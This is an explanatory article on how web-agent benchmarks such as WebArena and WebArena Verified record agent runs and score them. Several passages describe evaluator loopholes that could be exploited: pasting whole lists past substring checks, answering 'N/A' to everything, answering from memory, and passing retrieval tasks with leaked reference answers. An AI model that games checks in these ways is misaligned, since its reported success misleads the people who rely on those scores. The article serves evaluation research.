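# How benchmarks for web-browsing agents record pages and check answers

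## What is recorded when an AI agent uses a website

A web agent is an AI system that operates a browser. It receives a task in ordinary language, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo or posting a question to a forum, and tries to complete it by clicking, typing, scrolling and opening URLs. Most web agents are built around a large language model, often one that also takes images as input.

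A benchmark for web agents consists of a set of tasks, one or more websites on which to attempt them, and a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The main result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that the procedure marks as done. An arithmetic exam for a language model has the same form, but its questions are fixed and its answers are numbers. Websites change as shops update their prices and users add to forum threads. A task can also have more than one correct route through a site, and some tasks, such as deleting a review, have no written answer. A success rate therefore depends on how the tester recorded the run and checked the result, as well as on the agent.

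### One step of the loop

A run is a loop in which the browser displays a page and software around the browser turns that page into an observation, which is text or an image the model can process. The model replies with an action, the browser carries it out, and the site responds with a new page or a slightly changed version of the same one. The loop stops when the agent declares the task finished, with an answer if the task asked for one, or when it reaches a limit on steps.

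*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) formally describes how an agent interacts with the benchmark's self-hosted shop, forum and developer sites. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on the task, the current observation oₜ, and all its earlier actions and observations. The site then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives oₜ₊₁. In practice, the full history soon becomes too long for a model's input, so Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, gave their agent all its past actions but only the three most recent observations.

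The contents of an observation are a design choice. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserGym, a software environment for testing web agents. Its observations can include the messages exchanged with the user, the addresses of the open pages, any error from the last action, and the active page rendered as a DOM, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. A state is what a tester stores of the page at one step, usually the address, the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

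### DOM, accessibility tree and screenshot

The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's full internal tree of a page. It contains objects for all the elements, attributes and pieces of text in the page's markup, according to *Accessibility tree*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers. It preserves the page's full structure, but it can be very large. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 nodes per page in a dataset covering 137 real websites, while the median number of actions a task required on a page was six. On ServiceNow, the enterprise platform behind WorkArena, Drouin and colleagues found pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), even after removing scripts, styles and empty elements.

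Browsers derive the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry gives an element's role (button, link, heading), its name, and properties such as whether a checkbox is ticked. The tree omits most of the markup used only for layout and styling. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. Vardanyan founded a company that sells a browser agent, but anyone with a browser can repeat this comparison. The tree also omits some useful information. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately changes web pages, prints one wiki page in several formats. The HTML of a link on that page includes the address it leads to, but its tree entry has only the link's name and two flags, clickable and visible.

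Although the tree is comparatively compact, it is still long. Kwon and Lee ran three language models on WebArena and measured averages of roughly 6,100 to 7,200 tokens of observation per step. They also object that the tree leaves the page's organisation implicit. A grid of products becomes a repeating sequence of heading, link, image and text, and the agent has to work out which items belong together.

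The accessibility tree can include elements that users cannot see. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets the rules browsers use to compute the names in the tree. Under its working draft *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), text with zero opacity does not count as hidden, and neither does an element that is off screen or behind another object. Browsers keep all of these in the tree. This can help an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from the tree may be able to choose a button that an agent working from pictures must first scroll to. It can also mislead an agent. Vardanyan describes agents clicking on background elements while a dialog box covered them, because the tree did not reflect which layer was on top.

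A more basic weakness is that the tree depends on whoever built the site. If a developer never labelled a button, the tree contains a button with no name. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that in one corpus of interface screens, about 43% of the elements needing a description had none, as did 73% of input controls. These appear to be app screens, not web pages, and the figures are upper bounds because some of the unlabelled elements are decorative, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their interface on a canvas, an area that a program paints directly, so neither the DOM nor the tree has entries for the individual controls drawn there.

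A screenshot keeps layout, colour, images, charts and layering, and it works for any application that can appear on a screen. That is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark spanning desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots in its main tests. A screenshot normally leaves out anything outside the visible part of the page. It also records only pixels, not page elements, so the model has to work out where to click. Vardanyan found this unreliable for calendar cells 24 pixels wide. A common remedy is to print a number on each clickable element and have the model reply with the number. This works until a page has hundreds of these elements and the labels overlap.

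### One Magento page in three forms

Magento is software for running online shops, and its dashboard is an administration page for shop staff. Shen and colleagues show the start of this page as two versions of the accessibility tree. Some entries from the two versions are compared below.

| Rich tree | Simple tree |
|---|---|
| `[2]` link 'SALES' | `[2]` "Sales" |
| `[9]` link 'admin' | `[9]` "admin" |
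| `[10]` link with an empty name | no entry |
| `[25]` static text 'Scope:' | no entry at this point |
| `[12]` button 'All Store Views', hasPopup: menu | `[12]` button "All Store Views" |
| `[14]` button 'Reload Data' | `[14]` button "Reload Data" |

In picture form, the agent receives a screenshot of the visible part of the dashboard, with a number in the top left corner of each element it can use. Each element has the same number in all three forms. To choose which store's figures to look at, the agent replies `Click [12]`, and the software clicks the element with that number.

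Each of these differences could matter. From the rich tree, an agent can tell in advance that button 12 opens a menu and has to do with "scope". The simple tree omits both facts, but it is much shorter, and Shen and colleagues note that the rich tree's length makes it harder to train on. Link 10 is probably an unlabelled icon. A person looking at the picture might recognise it at once, but the rich tree shows only a link, with no indication of where it leads, and the simple tree leaves it out. The capitals also differ, so a program that compared "SALES" with "Sales" letter by letter would find no match.

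The number 12 also has no meaning outside this page. Software numbers the elements as it goes through the page's tree, so 12 may refer to something else on the next page. A reader of the log therefore needs the page state recorded with `Click [12]` to know which element was clicked.

### The trajectory and the hidden state

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, a benchmark on the memory of AI agents, define it as

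hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

where x is the task instruction and each action a stands before the observation o that followed it. Stored trajectories often carry more. In the web runs collected for *MemoWM* (2026), a study of what agents need to remember, every step has the goal, the address, the accessibility tree, the screenshot, information about the element, the action and the outcome.

Much of what is recorded is repetition, so a trajectory of thirty states may contain far fewer than thirty different pages. Kwon and Lee found that 52.9% of steps within a page neither added nor removed a DOM element. Their measure does not register a new value in an existing input box, so some of those steps did change something.

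The stored record can also differ from what the agent received. When a page exceeded a model's input limit, which was 8,000 tokens for one model, Drouin and colleagues cut text from the end until it fit. If the right button was near the bottom of a long page, a log of the full page would include it even though the model never received it. Someone reading that log could easily conclude that the agent had overlooked the button.

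The largest omission is the site itself. A shop's site has a database of products, customers and orders, but an observation includes only what the current page displays. Theorists call this arrangement a partially observable Markov decision process. In that theory, "state" means the full condition of the site, including the database, so "hidden state" is a safer name that avoids confusion with the stored page.

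Suppose an agent has to order two laptops with extra memory and reaches a page reading "Request submitted". The trajectory contains that page, but it doesn't show how many laptops the database recorded, or with how much memory, unless the agent opens the order afterwards. Zhao and colleagues had no access to the databases behind the real environments in their collection, so they used only questions for which the log holds explicit evidence.

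### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. The simplest check is to compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers stored beforehand. This works well for questions with short factual answers, but it is awkward when the agent answers in its own words, and it doesn't show how the agent reached its answer.

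For tasks that change something, it is better to check the final page or the database. One WebArena task is to post a question about whether you need a car in New York. The evaluator finds the latest post, then checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words. WorkArena queries the database to check whether an order has the right items in the right amounts. These checks accept any route to the goal, but they cover only what their designers thought of. An agent that placed the correct order but also cancelled someone else's could pass.

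Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence. Zhou and colleagues object that this penalises other valid sequences, and the objection seems decisive for all but very short tasks. A benchmark can still use actions as evidence without requiring a fixed sequence. WebArena Verified, a later revision of WebArena, checks for them in the recorded network traffic.

Finally, an evaluator can review the whole record. People can do this, but they are slow, and evaluations increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the actions and screenshots and gives a verdict. Shen and colleagues used one to select runs for training, and its verdicts agreed with those of WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time, but they used WebArena's evaluator for their published WebArena scores.

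An evaluator that is 88.9% accurate can overstate or understate an agent's success rate, depending on which errors it makes. A false negative is a correct run or answer that the evaluator marks as failed, and a false positive is a failed run or wrong answer that it marks as correct. If 40 of 100 runs succeeded, and the evaluator rejects 8 of those and accepts 3 of the 60 failures, it reports a success rate of 35%, and 89 of its 100 verdicts are right. With the same number of errors, it could report anything from 29%, if all 11 were false negatives, to 51%, if all were false positives.

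Errors of this sort also make the measured gap between agents smaller than the real one. Suppose a better agent succeeds in 80 runs out of 100, and the evaluator errs at the same rates as in the first case, rejecting a fifth of the successes and accepting a twentieth of the failures. The evaluator then counts 64 + 1 = 65 successes. The measured gap between the two agents is 30 points, although the real gap is 40, and even a perfect agent could not score above 80. False negatives matter more as agents improve, because there are more correct runs to reject.

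### Three ways to keep a task checkable

All of this assumes that the task's meaning hasn't changed since it was written. One way to ensure this is to freeze the site by self-hosting it, which means running a working web application from a fixed image that the tester can reset. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena this way, with scripts that return every site to the same starting condition. They avoided public websites because of CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep automated visitors out), unpredictable content changes and configuration changes. Self-hosting also lets the evaluator query the site's database. Freezing gives up breadth and some realism, because the results cover only a handful of copies, and the copies have faults of their own. Shen and colleagues report that search works reliably on Reddit but fails because of bugs in Postmill, the forum software that stands in for Reddit in WebArena.

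The alternative is to test the agent on a live site, a public website that its owner may change at any time, and judge the run afterwards. This exposes the agent to the variety of the real web and to its obstacles. When Shen and colleagues tested their agent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of public websites, they had to replace Google's search engine with Bing because of CAPTCHAs. Testers cannot query Amazon's database, so they have to judge the run from the agent's answer and the stored record. Online-Mind2Web uses an LLM to judge runs from screenshots. Live testing also gives up repeatability. Because of site drift, a change in a site's content or layout that alters or breaks a task after it was written, two agents tested a month apart can face different tasks with the same wording.

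A newer approach tests systems on recordings of earlier agent runs. For *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 1,540 of these recordings, called trajectories, from WebArena, WorkArena and an extension of WorkArena. They wrote 451 questions about what an experienced user of those sites would have learned. The system under test receives up to 500 trajectories per question and has to find the evidence in them. Only 52% of the collected runs had succeeded, and Wu and colleagues deliberately kept failed ones because many of the questions can be answered only from a run that went wrong. The recordings do not change, so every system is tested on the same material. However, a system can score well by finding the right page in a recording without showing that it could operate the site. The questions also cannot cover facts in a site's database that no page displayed during the recorded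 runs.

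## WebArena: tasks on self-hosted shop, forum and developer sites

Much of the method behind later web-agent benchmarks comes from WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues built in 2023. It has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, the shop's admin system, a forum, a GitLab server (where programmers store and discuss code), a map and Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues chose the main categories by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories, so the selection leans towards what computer scientists do online.

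WebArena's tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, with an average of 3.3 tasks per template. Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, the same template produces a simple task to fork one GitLab project (make your own copy of it) and a harder one to fork every project from Facebook. Some tasks span several sites. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map and write the route into a file on GitLab.

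### Filling the sites and resetting them

Most of the content comes from real websites. The shop runs on Magento and has about 90,000 products, with descriptions, prices and reviews from Amazon. The forum has 127,390 posts in 95 communities copied from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues picked many communities for northeastern US cities by hand, because the map covers only that region and they wanted tasks that use both the forum and the map. They sampled 300 projects for GitLab, some popular and some obscure. The admin system is less realistic, since it holds only the sample data from Magento's official guide.

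The agent starts logged in as a particular user. On the shop site, this user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so a question such as when "I" last bought shampoo has a definite answer. On the admin system, the user is the owner, who can change anything.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a fixed package containing the application, its database and all its data. Starting the image creates a container, a running copy that the agent can change. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the image, which takes from a few seconds to a minute.

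WebArena's instructions, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, call for resetting the sites after all 812 tasks, not after each one. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *WebArena-Pro* that changes from one task then persist into the next and can contaminate its result. For example, if an agent wrongly deletes some reviews, the stored answer to a later question about the number of reviews will be wrong. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) describe running into the same problem in *Surfer 2*, a report on an agent from the company H, and add that it makes running many tasks in parallel impractical.

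### The five checks

The strictest check, `exact_match`, requires the agent's answer to be identical to the reference answer. In one task, the agent must find the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". An agent that replies "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports false negatives of this kind in tasks where the agent was never told to return only the answer. False positives are harder to produce, though an agent could still pass with a lucky guess.

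`must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference text. For a task asking for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, it looks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". An agent that pasted in the whole customer list would pass, while "Miller, Sean" would fail even with the right address. A wrong price could also pass, because "$11.99" contains "1.99". The check allows alternatives, according to the documentation for OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, which reuses the original evaluation code, but these help only with wordings that someone foresaw. Andreux and colleagues counted 176 `must_include` tasks and 45 `exact_match` tasks, so more tasks risk wrongly passing an answer because of a substring than failing one because of an extra word.

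For answers whose format varies, `fuzzy_match` uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to compare the agent's answer with the reference. In one task, the agent must find the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh, and the references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". The model receives the question, a reference and the agent's answer, and is told to help a teacher grade a student. It replies "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and only "correct" scores. An answer of "2 hours 58 minutes" can therefore pass, and the model should reject an answer that swaps the two times, which a search for the bare numbers would accept.

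Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their judgement on 39 of 40 examples. It also made no mistakes on 900 dates and 900 durations in different formats. The second test is easier than it sounds, because they drew the wrong answers at random, and a random date is seldom close to the correct one. Miyai and colleagues later found correct answers that the model had rejected over superficial differences in format. The model also has no access to the website, so it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it matches a wrong reference answer.

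For navigation tasks, `url_match` compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with a stored address. When the task is to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the address must be that of GitLab's list filtered by the user's name. An agent that opened the list and then clicked on one of the requests would fail. An agent can also fail if it reaches the same list through a slightly different address. Andreux and colleagues found one task whose stored address had the wrong sorting parameter, `sort=created_asc` instead of `sort=created_date`. Because the check covers only the address, an agent could pass by typing in the right one, even if the page failed to load.

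The `program_html` check reads a field on a page after the run. In the task about needing a car in New York, it extracts the post's text with JavaScript and looks for "a car in NYC", then checks that the post's address contains "/f/nyc". A post asking "Do I need a car in New York City?" fails this check, while one saying that nobody needs a car in NYC passes. The JavaScript also depends on the names of the page's elements. ServiceNow, whose researchers later repaired the benchmark as WebArena Verified, calls such checks fragile because changes to the interface can break them.

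A task can need more than one check. The original code multiplies their results, so a run fails if any check returns zero. This reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If a task used three checks and each independently rejected 5% of correct runs, about 14% of correct runs would fail.

Some tasks have no solution. For example, the shop gives no contact number, so the expected answer to a request for one is "N/A". The success rates Zhou and colleagues report imply that there are 36 such tasks. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything without opening a page would score about 4.4%. An agent that answers "N/A" because it failed to find something gets the same credit as one that established it wasn't there.

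Faulty references may be a bigger problem than any single check. In one task, the agent has to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing. Miyai and colleagues found this case while reviewing 229 tasks that three agents had all failed, out of 684 that do not use the map. They judged 134 of the 229 to be faulty, 75 because of errors or ambiguities in the task and 59 because of the evaluation. They concluded that scores would level off at around 80%. That figure accounts only for false negatives, since they did not review runs that had passed. AgentRewardBench, a separate study, measured both false positives and false negatives on recorded runs.

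### From 14% to about 74%

In the first experiments, the best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of them. About half of the students' failures were misreadings or incomplete work, such as giving a distance when the task required a time. When the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored only 11.70%.

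Newer agents have surpassed those results. Steel.dev, a vendor that maintains a list of published scores, ranks WebTactix first at 74.3%, followed by OpAgent at 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%. These three scores date from December 2025 to February 2026 and rely on DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the scores probably understate what an agent could do with a current model. Andreux and colleagues reported 69.6% for Surfer 2 in October 2025. The largest agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 600 of the 812 tasks, or 73.9%, but on WebArena Verified, which uses different checks.

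All of these scores are close to the students' 78% and the estimated ceiling of 80%. Their order means little, though, because the testers did not all run the same test.

Andreux and colleagues replaced WebArena's string checks with five calls to GPT-4.1 and took the majority verdict. They also corrected 71 tasks. With the five judges but without the corrections, Surfer 2 scored 67.4%, about 18 tasks fewer than with them. They did not report a score under the original checks, so the effect of the judges is unknown. The judges could have raised the score by accepting harmless rewordings, or lowered it by rejecting answers that contained the right string by luck. A majority vote evens out random variation between calls, but five calls to the same model are likely to share the same systematic errors. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5–10%.

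The number of tasks also varies between papers. WebTactix's 74.3% is 594 successes out of 799 tasks, with 13 left out. Counting those 13 as failures would give 73.2% of the full 812. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 tasks of the repaired release because its testers could not download the Wikipedia data. Other papers leave out the map tasks; the map's location search has had faults since April 2025. *WebOperator* (2025) lists 109 tasks under the map and 48 that span several sites. Miyai and colleagues leave out 128 tasks when they exclude the map, presumably because some of the multi-site tasks also need it.

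Leaving out the multi-site tasks almost certainly inflates an agent's score. The mid-sized NorthCUA agent completed 540 of the 764 single-site tasks but only 12 of the 48 multi-site tasks. Its score is 68.0% on all tasks and 70.7% on the single-site tasks alone.

Some scores allow several attempts per task. "Pass@5" is the share of tasks where at least one of five attempts succeeded. *OpAgent* (2026) reports 38.1% at pass@5 for a single trained model, while the 71.6% on Steel.dev's list is for a system of the same name that combines several models. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with one attempt and 84.9% with ten. Repeated attempts reveal tasks that an agent can sometimes do, but they also give a lenient grader more chances to accept a wrong answer.

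A WebArena score measures the whole system, not just its model, even when the agent attempts each of the 812 tasks only once. Steel.dev lists GPT-4o at 13.05% in the WebArena team's own test, 23.5% with BrowserGym and 54.6% with WebOperator, which searches through several possible actions before choosing one. The GPT-4o versions may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

Small gaps between scores may be due to chance. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt scored 50.25% at full precision and 50.86%, or five more tasks, when compressed to 24 gigabytes. For an agent scoring near 70%, the standard error over 812 independent tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 812), or about 1.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The 0.4-point gap between OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent is therefore almost no evidence that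 one is better than the other.

### Tasks with images and tasks with more drudgery

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to tasks that require looking at pictures. It kept the shop and the forum and added a classified-ads site with 65,955 listings. About a quarter of the 910 tasks include an image in the instructions. In one of these, the agent is shown a man in a shirt and must add something similar to a wish list.

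A list of product numbers could not cover every acceptable shirt, so the evaluator finds the product's picture in the wish list and uses a vision model to answer two questions: is this a polo shirt, and is it green? Any green polo shirt can therefore pass, but if the vision model makes a mistake, the score will be wrong. Another new check compares two images by their visual structure. Koh and colleagues also added `must_exclude`, which fails any answer containing forbidden text and partly closes the loophole in `must_include`.

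Resets matter for purchase tasks here too. To check an order for the cheapest red blanket, the evaluator opens the customer's latest order and looks for a product code and the word "Red". If an earlier attempt had placed that order and nobody had reset the shop, a second attempt that did nothing would pass. The best agent in the first tests completed 16.4% of the tasks, while people completed 88.7%.

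WebChoreArena keeps WebArena's checks but uses longer, more tedious tasks. Its 532 tasks run on the shop, the admin system, the forum and GitLab. Some require the agent to collect many details from a page, do arithmetic on what it has read or apply a rule from one page on another. One task is to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours writing and checking the tasks, and they specified the answer format to avoid the false negatives they had found in WebArena.

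They left out the map partly because of its faults, such as a search that handles "cafe near NYU" but not "Starbucks near NYU". Another reason was that agents could answer some tasks from memory. When a task asked for airports within 30 km of a museum, agents recalled likely airports from training and answered correctly without finding them through the site. Checking the final answer doesn't show whether an agent found it by browsing.

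With BrowserGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.1% on WebChoreArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.8% and GPT-5 48.3%, while their WebArena scores barely differed. This supports the idea that faulty tasks kept WebArena scores from reflecting progress, although other agents have since scored higher there. Eight students who tried WebChoreArena scored 50.2%. Most of their errors came from miscounting or overlooking instructions, so their score reflects the limits of human patience more than the highest score possible. They attempted only 117 tasks, one per template, so their two-point lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence that people do better.

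Kerboua and colleagues' WebArena-Pro has 300 new tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, some involving audio or video, and resets the applications before every task. Each task is split into several criteria, all of which must pass. For many criteria, a program first checks the site's database or the answer, and a language model reviews the run only if the programmed checks fail. The model can therefore accept correct solutions that the program didn't anticipate, but it can't catch wrong solutions that the program has passed. The best agents, built on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 62.3%.

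## WebArena Verified: scoring from recorded network traffic

For *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ServiceNow reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks and replaced the checks, but kept the original websites. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers, and repaired evaluators that did not match their tasks. They also stopped using substring matching and language-model grading. Each run now produces two files, a structured reply from the agent and a log of the browser's network traffic, and ordinary code computes the score from them.

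### Instructions that code can check

Code can compare answers reliably only if the answers come in a known form. In task 107, the agent counts a shop's successful orders for each month from May to December 2022. The new instruction specifies a list in which each item has a "month" and a "count". According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, this wording is part of the instruction, so the agent reads it along with the task.

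Task 10 shows why this was necessary. It asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and agents wrote addresses in different ways. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, one agent gave a long sentence with the street, town, county and country. The revised task asks only for each airport's name, state and zip code. ServiceNow's sample answer lists two airports and that agent named only one, so its answer was probably incomplete as well as hard to compare.

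WebArena Verified replaced some open-ended questions with different ones. One template used to read, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." It now reads, "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product." A program can check the new version exactly, but it leaves out criticisms in higher-rated reviews, such as a complaint about the battery in a four-star review. Part of the gain in reliability therefore comes from no longer testing whether the agent can decide what counts as a criticism.

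### Task 108: from "Jan" to "january"

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide for new users, works through a stored run of task 108: "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". The agent looks up the orders in the shop's admin system and replies in JSON, a text format in which each value has a label. Its reply has four fields:

- `task_type` is RETRIEVE. The alternatives are NAVIGATE, for opening a page, and MUTATE, for changing something.
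- `status` is SUCCESS.
- `retrieved_data` contains the five months and their counts.
- `error_details` is empty.

The evaluator then converts each value to a standard form before comparing it with the reference answer.

| Agent's reply | After normalisation | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Jan", 12 | "january", 12.0 | "january", 12.0 |
| "Feb", 7 | "february", 7.0 | "february", 7.0 |
| "March", 5 | "march", 5.0 | "march", 5.0 |
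| "April", 9 | "april", 9.0 | "april", 9.0 |
| "May", 5 | "may", 5.0 | "may", 5.0 |

ServiceNow calls this step type-aware normalisation because the conversion depends on the type of data. Dates, currency, coordinates and web addresses also have their own rules. The converted values must match exactly. All five rows match, so the run scores 1.0. If the agent had swapped the counts for January and April, it would have scored 0.

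The normalisation rules cover only some variations, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can still fail. The result file contains the reply before and after normalisation, which makes such a mistake easy to find.

Task 108 is scored without the network log. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* notes that retrieval tasks may have no network check. An agent that got the five counts from a leaked copy of the answers would therefore pass. This is a real risk because ServiceNow publishes the reference answers with the tasks. The testers behind *Web$hell* stopped their agents from searching or opening pages that contained benchmark answers, including some on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

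### Status codes in place of "N/A"

WebArena Verified no longer accepts "N/A", WebArena's catch-all answer for impossible tasks. The agent must instead choose one of five status codes that give the reason, such as NOT_FOUND_ERROR or PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR, and the evaluator accepts only the expected one. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* estimates that an agent guessing among M codes would be right about once in M attempts, so random guesses among five codes would succeed on about seven of WebArena's 36 impossible tasks. That is 0.9% of the benchmark, compared with 4.4% for always answering "N/A". An agent that always chose NOT_FOUND_ERROR would do better than random guessing if most of the impossible tasks involve something missing.

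The codes also create a new way for a correct run to fail. In ServiceNow's examples, the right code is PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR when a user lacks the admin role needed to delete a project, but ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR when a user's role does not allow direct access to the billing page. An agent could easily understand either situation and still pick the other code.

### Task 44: finding a page visit in the log

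Task 44 is to "Open my todos page" on GitLab. There is no answer to compare, so the evaluator checks where the browser went. It uses the network trace, a log of every request the browser sent and every response it received. The trace is stored as a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a standard format that web developers use for debugging. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, its contents include addresses, request methods, headers, status codes, response bodies and timings.

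In ServiceNow's walk-through, a person acts as the agent. They click "To-Do List" in the sidebar, close the browser, and report NAVIGATE and SUCCESS. One evaluator checks this reply, and the other searches the trace for a visit to `/dashboard/todos`. Opening one page can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts, so the second evaluator uses the request headers to find the requests that loaded a page. It also replaces the tester's server address with a placeholder, so the result does not depend on where the site was running.

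WebArena Verified fixes several weaknesses of WebArena's `url_match`. Its evaluator can require a response status of 200, meaning the server returned the page normally, and can ignore parts of an address that change between visits, such as session numbers. Under the old check, an agent that ran out of steps while it happened to be on the right page would pass. Now it fails unless it also reports success in its reply.

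The check can be stricter than the task, however. In ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the sample result for task 676, which involves opening the admin system's order list, lists the dashboard as the expected "referer", the page the browser came from. Browsers send no referer when someone types in an address, so an agent that went straight to the order list that way would fail if the evaluator enforced this. Requiring a referer would bring back a little of the problem with fixed action sequences.

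For tasks that change something on the site, the evaluator looks for the request that made the change. This request is less likely to change with the site's design than the page elements that `program_html` read, but it is indirect evidence, because the trace records what the browser sent and how the server responded, not what the database contains. Some web applications respond to a rejected form with an ordinary redirect and an error message, which could look like success in the trace. The evaluator also has a setting that accepts any matching request in the run, not just the last one, so an agent that made the right change and then undid it could pass.

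ServiceNow acknowledges that the check cannot confirm that particular text appeared on a page or inspect the state of a program running in the browser. The HAR file contains much of the text, because it includes response bodies, but the evaluator does not use that text. Some newer test sites record some of this missing information in event logs built into their pages.

### Re-scoring a run after the site is gone

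Scoring requires only the task definitions, the evaluator's code and the two files from the run. Anyone who has these can score the run years later, even if the tester has deleted the website. This was impossible for WebArena tasks that used `program_html`, because the evaluator had to open the site before the tester reset it.

If someone discovers that the shop in task 108 had six successful orders in May, not five, they can correct the reference answer and re-score every stored run without running an agent or paying for a model. Each result also includes the software version, the task's revision number and two checksums (codes computed from a file's contents), one for the evaluator's code and one for the task data. If the same run scores 1 today and 0 next year, the checksums show which of the two changed.

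Re-scoring an old run cannot fix an unclear instruction, because the agent answered the question as it was originally worded. Most earlier WebArena runs also lack the structured reply. WebArena Verified has since renamed two of the reply's fields, from `action` and `results` in the early documentation to `task_type` and `retrieved_data` in later versions, so old replies may need converting.

Stored runs can't be used to test a new agent, which needs working websites. ServiceNow announced site images up to 92% smaller than the originals (*WebArena-Verified*, 2026). But the Wikipedia and map sites need separate downloads, which ServiceNow puts at about 100 GB and 60 GB.

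The 23 tasks that *Web$hell* left out for lack of the Wikipedia data are only 2.8% of the benchmark, but they are almost half of its multi-site tasks, the category on which agents do worst. *Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) gives the number of single-site tasks for each of the other five sites. Together with the 48 multi-site tasks, these add up to 812, the benchmark's total, so every Wikipedia task must be among the 48. None of the three agents that Feng and colleagues tested completed more than one multi-site task.

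### How much the repairs changed

The new checks reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues evaluated. If this is a relative reduction, 100 wrongly failed runs would become 89, which is modest given how many faulty tasks Miyai and colleagues found. If it means 11 percentage points, the false-negative rate might have fallen from 20% to 9% of correct runs, which would remove more than half of the errors. The effect would also differ between agents, because exact string matching is more likely to wrongly fail an agent that replies in full sentences than one that replies in single words.

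In preliminary experiments, Feng and colleagues compared WebArena Verified with custom evaluation functions for individual tasks, in the style of the original WebArena. The custom functions produced false positives, passing some runs with formatting errors and made-up answers that only a full inspection of the trace revealed. Feng and colleagues then used WebArena Verified for their main results. They do not say how many false positives there were, and they report no cases where the trace check was wrong and the custom function right, so the comparison supports the new checks only weakly.

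El Hattami and colleagues also changed how results are reported. They give 95% confidence intervals, and they average results within each template before averaging across templates, so that a template with many similar tasks doesn't dominate the score. If an agent completes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, its plain success rate is 83%, but its template average is 50%. Feng and colleagues used the plain rate, so two papers that use the same evaluator may report different quantities.

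### A hard subset of 137 or 258 tasks

El Hattami and colleagues also introduced WebArena Verified Hard, a subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%, which is also the share of tasks it leaves out. The subset of the same name in the released package has 258 tasks and leaves out only 68%.

ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* describes how the company chose the 258 tasks. ServiceNow estimated each task's difficulty from eight agents' runs, using a statistical model that relates the chance of success to the number of steps taken. It then selected up to three tasks from each category, or two if the category was easy. It included all 48 multi-site tasks and left out the single-site map tasks because of what it calls contamination.

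ServiceNow does not explain why the subset grew. Adding the multi-site tasks cannot be the whole reason, because the other 210 tasks outnumber the original 137. Only 48.1% of the 258 tasks, or about 124, have a predicted success rate of 20% or less, which is ServiceNow's threshold for "hard". The first subset may have been closer to a list of hard tasks, with easier ones added later to cover more categories, but this is a guess. A score on WebArena Verified Hard is difficult to interpret unless the tester says how many tasks it covers.

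Both subsets probably contain a higher proportion of faulty tasks than the full benchmark. If a task's reference answer is still wrong, every agent that answers correctly will fail, and the task will look very difficult.

### Agents that bypass the browser

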